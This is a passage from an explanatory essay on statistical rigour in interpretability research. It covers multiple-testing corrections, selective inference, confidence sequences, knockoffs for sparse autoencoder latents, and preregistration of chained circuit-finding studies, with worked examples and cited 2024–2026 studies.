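The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, $N$. If each of $N$ irrelevant candidates has a $0.05/N$ chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is at most 5%, regardless of how their scores are related.

A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the candidates that pass. The usual procedure, named after Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

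$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{N}$$

and keeps the first $k$ candidates. With $q = 0.1$, at most 10% of the kept candidates are false positives on average, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 latents respond differently to deceptive and honest prompts, each with a true difference of four standard errors. On average, a researcher would get these results:

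| Rule | Cut-off for $p$ | Real latents found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 98 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, $q = 0.1$ | about 0.0008 | 74 | 8 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 29 | 0.05 |

The Bonferroni correction suits a claim about one particular latent, while controlling the false discovery rate is better for a list of latents to study further, where a few wrong entries do little harm.

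In a chain, it is easy to use the wrong $N$ by counting only the candidates that reached the last stage. Suppose a researcher starts with the earlier dictionary of 10,000 random latents, keeps the 20 with the strongest correlations on 100 prompts, and then tests those 20 on the same prompts. Dividing 0.05 by 20 gives a cut-off of 0.0025, but these latents already have the smallest 0.2% of the p-values, so all 20 pass in about 87% of such studies. Dividing by 10,000 instead keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

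Dividing by 20 would be correct if the last stage used new prompts, or if the filter's score didn't help predict which null candidates pass the test. The count also has to include searches the researcher dropped. If they searched dictionaries from 12 layers and reported only the best layer, $N$ is 120,000.

### Conditioning on the selection

Even with the right $N$, Bonferroni can give a misleading interval for the winning candidate. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulation with one real effect among many null candidates, the winner's Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time. The interval contained the true value every time the real candidate won, but only 81.1% of the time when a null candidate won, so a researcher who has picked the wrong candidate is also more likely to be wrong about the size of its effect.

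Selective inference is designed to give the right error rate in both cases. It considers only the data sets that would have led the researcher to select this candidate, and computes how often the candidate's score would be this high among them.

In the simplest case, a score $Y$ has a true mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1, and the researcher reports it only if it is above 2. Reported scores follow a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below 2 removed and the rest scaled up. If the true effect is zero, the chance that a reported score is at least $y$ is

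$$p_{\text{selective}} = \frac{P(Z \ge y)}{P(Z \ge 2)}$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. Intervals for $\mu$ come from the same truncated curve.

| Score | Ordinary $p$ | Selective $p$ | Ordinary 90% interval | Selective 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.006 | 0.27 | 0.9 to 4.1 | −3.6 to 3.9 |
| 4.0 | 0.00003 | 0.0014 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 2.1 to 5.6 |

A score of 2.5 is weak evidence, because more than a quarter of the null scores that pass the cut-off are at least that high. A score of 4 is far above the cut-off, so the correction hardly changes its interval.

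When the researcher reports the highest of several independent scores, the runner-up's score serves as the cut-off. A winner at 3.5 has a selective p-value of 0.0035 if the runner-up scored 1.5, but 0.69 if it scored 3.4. In the second case, choosing between two close scores uses up most of the information in the winner's score and leaves little for the test, so the high p-value doesn't mean that the winner has no effect. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that confidence intervals computed this way are infinitely wide on average.

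Researchers can add a little random noise to the scores before choosing the winner, then use the original scores for the test. This makes the intervals much shorter and only slightly worsens the choice. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) develops this approach for selection on p-values.

All these versions require an exact selection rule, so they can't help someone who browsed latents for an afternoon and picked an interesting one.

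### From one cut-off to a whole pipeline

Shiraishi, Matsukawa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference*, extended the method to chains of data-cleaning and selection steps. One of their pipelines fills in missing outcomes with the mean, removes outliers, and keeps the five features (input variables) most correlated with the outcome. It then runs two more selection methods on those five and keeps every feature either one picks. The test concerns a selected feature's regression coefficient.

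No simple formula gives the cut-off for such a chain, so the software searches for it. It holds fixed every part of the data that carries no information about the coefficient, $z$. The remaining possible data sets lie on a line:

$$y(z) = a + bz$$

Here $y(z)$ is the list of outcomes, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed lists of numbers. Each step of the pipeline gives the same output over some range of $z$. Where the ranges for all the steps overlap, the whole pipeline removes the same outliers and selects the same features. The software searches along the line for every interval of $z$ that gives the original output, then compares the observed $z$ with a normal distribution restricted to those intervals.

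For example, suppose that the pipeline gives the same output when $z$ is between 1 and 1.8 standard errors and when it is above 3, and the observed value is 3.2. The one-sided p-value is

$$\frac{P(Z \ge 3.2)}{P(1 \le Z \le 1.8) + P(Z \ge 3)} = \frac{0.0007}{0.124} \approx 0.006$$

A shortcut that uses only the stretch containing 3.2 gives 0.51. It is also a valid test, but it discards most of the evidence.

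In simulations with no real effects, the ordinary test gave too many false positives, while Shiraishi and colleagues' test kept the rate at 5%, even when cross-validation had chosen the pipeline from 32 options. On samples of 200 rows from eight real data sets, the full test gave a significant result 40% to 91% of the time, compared with 6% to 15% for the shortcut. The theory assumes normal noise with a known variance, though in simulations small departures from these assumptions seemed to do little harm. Running time rose steeply with the number of rows.

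Someone had to derive a rule by hand for each step in these pipelines. *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) replaced those rules with software called AutoSI, which computes the ranges from ordinary code. It stores every intermediate number as a ratio of two polynomials in $z$. When the code compares two numbers, the result can change only where the numerator or denominator of their difference equals zero. AutoSI finds the nearest such points, which mark the ends of the current stretch, and reruns the code just past the upper one.

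On seven real data sets, AutoSI's test was significant in 30% to 84% of samples, compared with 13% to 68% for a Bonferroni correction that counted every subset of features the algorithm might have selected. With 20 features, there are more than a million such subsets. Katsuoka and colleagues also tried splitting the data, but this gave too many false positives when neighbouring rows had correlated noise, because the two halves were not independent. Prompts that share a template could cause the same problem.

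### Why searches through a network are harder

AutoSI handles only deterministic algorithms that always finish, make every decision by comparing numbers, and calculate using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A transformer doesn't qualify because its softmax function uses exponentials.

Selective p-values are easier to compute for some simpler networks, such as those built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network of these units is piecewise linear, meaning that it is linear within each of many regions of its input. *si4onnx* (2025) describes software that computes selective p-values for these networks by narrowing the range of $z$ layer by layer. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) also relies on piecewise linearity, and *Statistical Test for Attention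 Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) proposes a test for transformers that process images. But the computation can be heavy, because the test requires finding every data set that would have given the same result, as *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020) explains.

Language models pose a further problem because prompts consist of discrete tokens, so there is no line of prompts to move along. Researchers may be able to avoid this by working with scores instead. Attribution patching uses gradients to produce one average score per component. Over many prompts these averages are roughly normal, and a filter that keeps the top 20 components only compares them. The conditioning then depends only on the averages and their correlations, not on the network's internal calculations.

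Conditioning on the result of the search doesn't work when the search trains something, as when Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in an MLP. Almost any change to the prompts would change the trained direction slightly, so very few data sets would give exactly the same one. Conditioning on that direction therefore leaves almost no information for the test. The practical choice is to test the direction on new prompts.

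AI agents that choose their own analyses raise a similar problem. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes correcting a p-value using its distribution given that the agent chose that analysis. Nobody knows this distribution in advance, but researchers could estimate it by rerunning the agent on many simulated null data sets, which they can't easily do with a human analyst.

### Intervals that survive repeated checking

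Researchers also make choices while they are testing a circuit, such as when to stop and where to look for failures. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods for such choices to interpretability. The researcher starts by declaring the estimand, the quantity that the study is meant to estimate:

$$\theta = E_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

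Here $X$ is an input from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The choice of $\Pi$ can greatly affect the result. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, then swapped some of the remaining units' activations with those from another image and made the matching swaps in the original network. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

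An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests, $n$, in advance and doesn't stop early because the result looks good. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that all contain the true value at once with high probability:

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the allowed error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 2,000 tests, this gives a margin of ±0.070, compared with ±0.030 from the same kind of bound when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

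Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a method based on betting. For each possible value $m$ of the average score, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that $m$ is wrong:

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ can depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\delta = 20$ is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ for which the money has reached 20. For example, if a circuit scores 0.97 on every prompt and the gambler always bets 0.5 against an average of 0.90, the money grows by 3.5% per prompt and passes 20 on prompt 88.

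Asiaee tested the method by checking the interval after every ten samples and stopping as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% sequence still contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 runs.

A researcher who finds a failure may want to try more interventions like it, but this makes failures look more common than they are. To correct for this, the researcher can draw only part of the sample from the suspicious cases and the rest from $\Pi$, then weight each result by the intervention's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. Suppose a circuit fails only on one kind of intervention, always fails on it, and that kind makes up 1% of $\Pi$. If 30% of the samples target that kind and the rest come from $\Pi$, it makes up 30.7% of the tests. Each failure then gets a weight of $0.01/0.307 \approx 0.033$, which brings the estimated failure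 rate back to 1%. In Asiaee's comparisons, targeted sampling didn't lower the median number of samples needed to confirm high fidelity or to rule it out.

These guarantees cover one estimand that the researcher chose in advance. For the best of $K$ candidates, Asiaee suggests using $\delta/K$ for each, dropping clearly worse candidates early, or controlling the false discovery rate with a method that allows repeated checking. Using $\delta/K$ can take few extra prompts. In the betting example, the money has to reach $20K$ instead of 20, which takes 232 prompts for 144 heads and 511 for 2.1 million latents. The correction is also valid if the candidates were first filtered on the same prompts, as long as $K$ counts every candidate in the original search.

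### Certified circuits in GPT-2

Asiaee applied the method to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the clean logit difference recovered by patching the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run. Scores below 0 counted as 0 and scores above 1 counted as 1, so a circuit that overshot the clean logit difference got the same score as one that matched it exactly.

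| Circuit | Average recovery | Samples to certify at least 0.90 | Samples to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simpler sequence, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 samples to reach 0.90 and didn't reach 0.95 within 2,000.

The results are precise, but they don't single out a circuit, because three name movers pass the same thresholds as 13 heads. In the original circuit study, disabling the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so a certificate that heads can restore a behaviour doesn't show that the model depends on them. Asiaee acknowledges that the method deals with estimation and not identification. It can show how well a circuit scores on a stated test, but not whether the circuit captures the model's causal structure.

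### Fake latents as a control

Knockoffs are fake variables that help researchers estimate how many of their findings are false. Enkhbayar (2025) used them in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* to find latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. The data were 4,096 film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of the autoencoder's 32,768.

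Software then generated a fake partner for each of the 512 without using the labels. Swapping any latent with its partner should leave the statistical relationships among all the latents and fakes unchanged. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict sentiment from all 1,024 variables and computed

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the real latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ the weight on its partner. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction beyond what the other latents provide, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. Let $A(t)$ be the number of latents with a $W_j$ of $t$ or more, and $B(t)$ the number with a $W_j$ of $-t$ or less. The selection threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

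$$1 + B(t) \le q\,A(t)$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. Since 10% of 129 is 12.9, at most 11 latents could have had a $W_j$ of −0.158 or less.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents examined carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The second claim is too strong, because a latent that carries this information can still miss the threshold if the evidence is weak. The 10% limit on false discoveries is also an average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of the 129 latents selected here could be false. Enkhbayar reports that the selected latents' average $W_j$ was 5.4 times the average magnitude of the others'. This ratio doesn't independently confirm the result, because selecting latents by $W_j$ creates a gap by itself. Selecting the top quarter of values from normally distributed noise would give a ratio of about 2.

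The guarantee also depends on how closely the fakes resemble real latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model with correlations estimated from the data. Real latents are often exactly zero and never negative, so a fake from this model can be easy to tell apart from the real latent it is paired with. A researcher could check for the resulting errors by shuffling the sentiment labels many times and counting how often any latents pass.

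The activation filter didn't use the labels, so it shouldn't inflate the results, but the guarantee covers only the 512 latents that passed. Enkhbayar never tested the other 98%, which could have included a rarely active latent that responds to sarcasm.

Knockoffs also test only association, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show how poorly association can predict the effect of an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Setting the latent with the strongest association score to zero barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while doing the same to the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their wider results agree. When they removed single latents, predictions based on a linear probe got the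 direction of the effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on gradients. A low false discovery rate doesn't solve this problem, because a latent can have a real association with a behaviour even if changing the latent has little effect on that behaviour.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
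| Bonferroni | Valid p-values and a count of every candidate searched | At most a 5% chance of any false positive | Real effects that miss the strict cut-off |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Valid p-values for every candidate searched, with suitable dependence | A limit on the average share of false positives | Which of the kept candidates are false |
| Selective inference | An exact selection rule and the distribution of the scores | The stated error rate, given that this candidate won | The effect's size after a close contest, and most trained searches |
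| Confidence sequences | A bounded score and stated distributions of inputs and interventions | Valid intervals whenever the researcher stops | Whether the score measures the mechanism |
| Knockoffs | Labels and a good model of how the latents vary together | A limit on the average share of false positives | Causal effects, and latents removed beforehand |

If a template can supply new prompts, the simplest valid approach is probably to test the finalists on them and apply a Bonferroni correction. With ten finalists, the cut-off is 0.005, however the earlier stages were run. Selective inference is more useful when new data are hard to get and the selection rule is simple, such as keeping the 20 candidates with the highest average scores. If researchers reuse the same data, a correction can account only for the candidates and rules they recorded.

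## Preregistration: fixing the decision rules in advance

Researchers can also preregister a study, which means recording its hypotheses, candidates, methods and decision rules before they see any results, with a date that others can check. Readers can then see whether a researcher thought of a hypothesis only after seeing the results, which psychologists call HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), or changed the analysis until it gave a significant result.

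A pre-analysis plan, a term common in economics, specifies both the hypothesis and the details of the analysis, including the variables, exclusions and exact tests. This closes many forking paths that registering only a hypothesis leaves open. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This also guards against publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones.

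### The track record in other fields

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

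Other things also changed around 2000, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Kaplan and Irvin checked some alternative explanations and found, for instance, that about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). Better evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported nearly as many successes as before.

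Registered reports also contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 comparison of psychology papers by Scheel and colleagues, in which the results supported the first hypothesis tested in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers. Part of this gap may arise because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they doubt. The format doesn't seem to lower quality. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and about the same for novelty and creativity.

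The evidence for ordinary preregistration is mixed. Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. However, they had larger samples, which detect more real effects and could have hidden a fall in false positives. Two earlier comparisons found a lower share of positive results in preregistered work (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both included registered reports.

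In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One suggested reason is that companies registered the trials they expected to succeed. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues compared 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the signs of p-hacking, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs. Registration therefore probably helps only if it is detailed enough to rule out some analyses.

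### What a plan for a chain has to fix

The preregistration plan for a chained pipeline has to fix the rules for selecting components, because researchers can't name which ones the second stage will test until the first stage has selected them. In a drug trial, by contrast, researchers can name the drug and the outcome in advance.

The plan should set each stage's score, cut-off and prompts. It also needs rules for ties and for stopping, which are easy to forget. Ties can decide which components survive, as they did in Sheng and Fu's lists of attention heads. Without a stopping rule, the researcher could keep adding prompts until an effect looks clear.

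The plan should specify what happens if nothing passes a stage. Without such a rule, a researcher will be tempted to lower the cut-off, and an AI agent with Mechanist's instructions may switch to another method. The plan also has to specify which results would count as failure, because a study doesn't test a hypothesis if every possible result would support it in some way.

A good check is whether two people working independently from the same plan and data would select the same components and reach the same verdict.

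### A specimen plan

The following plan is for a new version of the invented study of user expertise, run on an open chat model with 1,024 attention heads. Each prompt pair contains the same question from a professional and from a layperson.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | A group of at most 15 heads carries much of the information about the user's expertise that affects how technical the answer is |
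| Materials | Named versions of the model and code; 30 medical and 30 legal question templates with 10 prompt pairs each; a recorded random seed assigns 10 medical and 10 legal templates to each stage |
| Measure | The logit of a technical term minus that of a plain one, with both terms listed for every template; the "gap" is the average for professionals minus the average for laypeople |
| Entry check | If the gap is below 0.5 on the first stage's prompts, stop and report the study as unscoreable |
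| Stage 1: screen | Use attribution patching to estimate how much of the gap disappears when each head gets its activation from the layperson's prompt; keep the 50 heads with the largest estimates, plus any tied with the 50th |
| Stage 2: select | Patch each of these heads exactly on the second set of prompts; keep those that remove at least 2% of the gap; if none or more than 15 pass, stop and report that the claim failed |
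| Stage 3: confirm | Patch all the remaining heads together on the third set; compute the share of the gap removed, with a 95% interval based on variation between templates; repeat with 199 random groups that have the same number of heads in each layer |
| Supported | The whole interval is at or above 20%, and at most 9 random groups remove as much of the gap as the chosen heads |
| Failed | The whole interval is below 20%, or at least 10 random groups remove as much |
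| Inconclusive | Any other result of stage 3 |
| Stopping | Run each stage once, on all its prompts, and add none |
| Changes | Write a dated amendment before running the stage it affects; label anything later as exploratory |

The limit of 9 random groups corresponds to a p-value of (1 + 9)/(199 + 1) = 0.05. The final test needs no correction for the 1,024 heads in the original search, because it uses new templates and tests one group of heads once.

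In the original study, the researcher dropped the legal questions after seeing that they didn't work. This plan keeps both subjects in the main result, so a separate result for medical questions would be exploratory. The 2% and 20% thresholds are judgements, and a full plan would justify them, perhaps with a pilot on other templates.

The plan doesn't make the methods any better, and the first stage can still miss an important head.

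### How registered predictions turned out

A few recent studies of neural networks have published complete lists of their registered predictions. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained small language models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and then lost this rule in the same training run. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored.

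Li and Sreedhar treated a prediction as unscoreable if a measurement or intervention failed a check they had fixed in advance. In one case, they edited the training text to weaken the pronoun rule, and the model lost the rule as predicted. But in two of three runs the edit also damaged unrelated abilities, so they didn't count the result as a success, as they easily could have without the check.

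Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether different AI models represent the same inputs in similar ways. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, they list every registered prediction next to its outcome, with the failures in bold. Some of their rules stopped later tests when an earlier step failed, as rules for a chained method should. One main test required an estimator that could pass a preliminary check, and they never ran it because every candidate failed. In another experiment, they predicted that a correction for chance would weaken the link between a model's size and its similarity to other models by at least 0.10. The drop was 0.034, so they skipped three further tests that depended on this prediction.

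Other entries show that a registered rule can still be a bad one. Shi and colleagues had decided to describe one pattern of results as "genuine global loss" of a trend. The pattern appeared although the trend was still there, so the label is listed in the table as false as worded. Another rule required at least 70% of the links shared by two models to be of a certain type, but about 85% of randomly selected links would be of that type. Shi and colleagues report both problems themselves, along with 12 deviations from their plans and seven design errors. Testing the decision rules on random data or a null network before registering them would have shown that the 70% threshold was too easy to meet.

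*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a smaller registration for a study of Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model architecture. The plan covered the set of interventions and the main predictions. Later additions appear as dated amendments if they were made before the runs, and as post-hoc analyses if they were made during revision.

### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, but anyone with access to a language model can run an experiment on it before registering. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way around this for studies that use language models to label data. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it with a list of eligible model families, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released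 afterwards.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. When they tried each successful hack on the next model released, it failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%).

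They also followed their own proposal. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026 and ran it on Grok 4.20, which xAI released six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

The diary results suggest that most of those hacks were luck. Across all models, 44 of the 184 valid results (24%) passed the 53% mark. A combination that had passed on one model passed on the next 27% of the time, so it was hardly more likely to pass than any other. Waiting for a new model guards well against this kind of luck, but less well against a bias that successive models share. Such a bias may have affected the reviews, where 26% of the hacks carried over although only 12% of all valid results passed the mark.

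The protocol didn't seem to make real effects harder to detect. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model detected the difference about as often as a second run of the same model did. The wait for the next eligible release was also short, with a median of about ten days from a random day in the period they studied.

An interpretability researcher could do the same with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The plan would name the eligible model families and any other requirements, such as a published sparse autoencoder for the new model. It would have to give selection rules instead of naming heads, because particular heads don't carry over to a new model. If the finding failed to replicate, the original result might have been luck, or the new model might work differently. Running the same plan on the old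 model with new prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Public registries and local files

Thomas and colleagues registered on AsPredicted, a public website that records when a plan is submitted. Many machine-learning researchers instead keep a dated file on their own systems. Li and Sreedhar committed their predictions to version control software, which records every change to a set of files, and released the file with their code. Chen's registration for the study of explanation scores is also a file, intended for release with the code.

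A local record helps researchers remember what they decided and when. It is weaker evidence for outsiders, because its owner can change a file's date or rewrite the version control history. Local records can also fail when researchers are honest. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, an automatic check was meant to confirm that the predictions came before the scores, but it searched an unused folder, so the evidence for the order is now the files' creation times.

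Local files also don't show how many plans a researcher wrote. Someone could write ten, run them all and release only the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework, another registry, requires plans to become public after an embargo. Neither measure is perfect, but uploading an existing file to a registry takes only a few minutes.

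### Objections to registering interpretability studies

A common objection to preregistration is that interpretability is exploratory. Researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen a good deal of a network's behaviour, and a plan for every stage could stop them from following up a surprise. They can avoid this by exploring freely, settling on a circuit, and then registering only the confirmation stage, which is one test of the circuit on new prompts. This plan can name the components because they have already been found, and it may fit on a page.

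Testing components on held-out prompts already protects the result from earlier selection. Registering the test also prevents the researcher from choosing the measure or the pass mark after seeing the results. Registration doesn't reveal what the exploratory stages missed, so it gives stronger support to the claim that the tested components matter than to the claim that no others do.

The objection that experiments are too quick to run is harder to answer. A heart trial takes years, but patching 144 heads on a few hundred prompts can take minutes. A researcher could run the confirmation test, see that it works and then register it. Registering the test before a new model is released, then running it on that model, prevents this. A weaker safeguard is to have a colleague write the confirmation prompts after the registration date. Someone determined to cheat could still get around that, but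 most forking paths come from honest researchers who would not register a test they had already run.

Critics also say that plans are often vague, or that researchers ignore them. The economics results suggest that vagueness is a real problem. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can register the analysis code itself, which leaves much less room for interpretation. But even registered code can need amendments. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, two of the four amendments corrected programming errors in code they had already frozen. A deviation does little harm if it is recorded with a date and a reason, because readers can then judge whether it affects the result.

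Even a precise plan can commit researchers to a poor choice, or to one of many equally good ones. They can reduce this risk by registering a multiverse of analyses, as Mahale did for circuit discovery.

### Review that continues after publication

Preregistration helps readers only if someone compares the plan with the paper, and some problems emerge only when someone repeats the work. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that interpretability has no standard way to do such checks. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a neural network performs the same task. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed.

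Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a shared website to complement ordinary peer review. Researchers would post results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, a correction or a half-finished experiment, and others could comment or continue the work at any time. Much of this information is now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews and experiments, which might help them when they apply for jobs.

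Lan and colleagues propose turning recurring advice into guidelines, each with its own page of evidence for and against. Examples include testing a method on random models and reporting cases where it fails. Some researchers worry that standards would restrict a young field, so Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and easy to revise. They also warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

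The part of the proposal most relevant to chained methods is a record of what each claim depends on, down to particular experiments and plots. If any of these turned out wrong, software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. For example, if someone found a serious error in how a study selected its misalignment latents, the software would warn people relying on the web documents that Vetter and colleagues linked to such latents. AI agents would trace these connections and rerun code, and people would check their work. Auditors could also check whether researchers registered a hypothesis in advance or formed it after seeing the results.

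Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to score how well the evidence supports each claim. The score would have to account for overlap between tests, such as shared prompts.

The proposal is untested. Lan and colleagues have not yet gathered users for the website, which would depend on researchers spending time on checks that currently do little for their careers.
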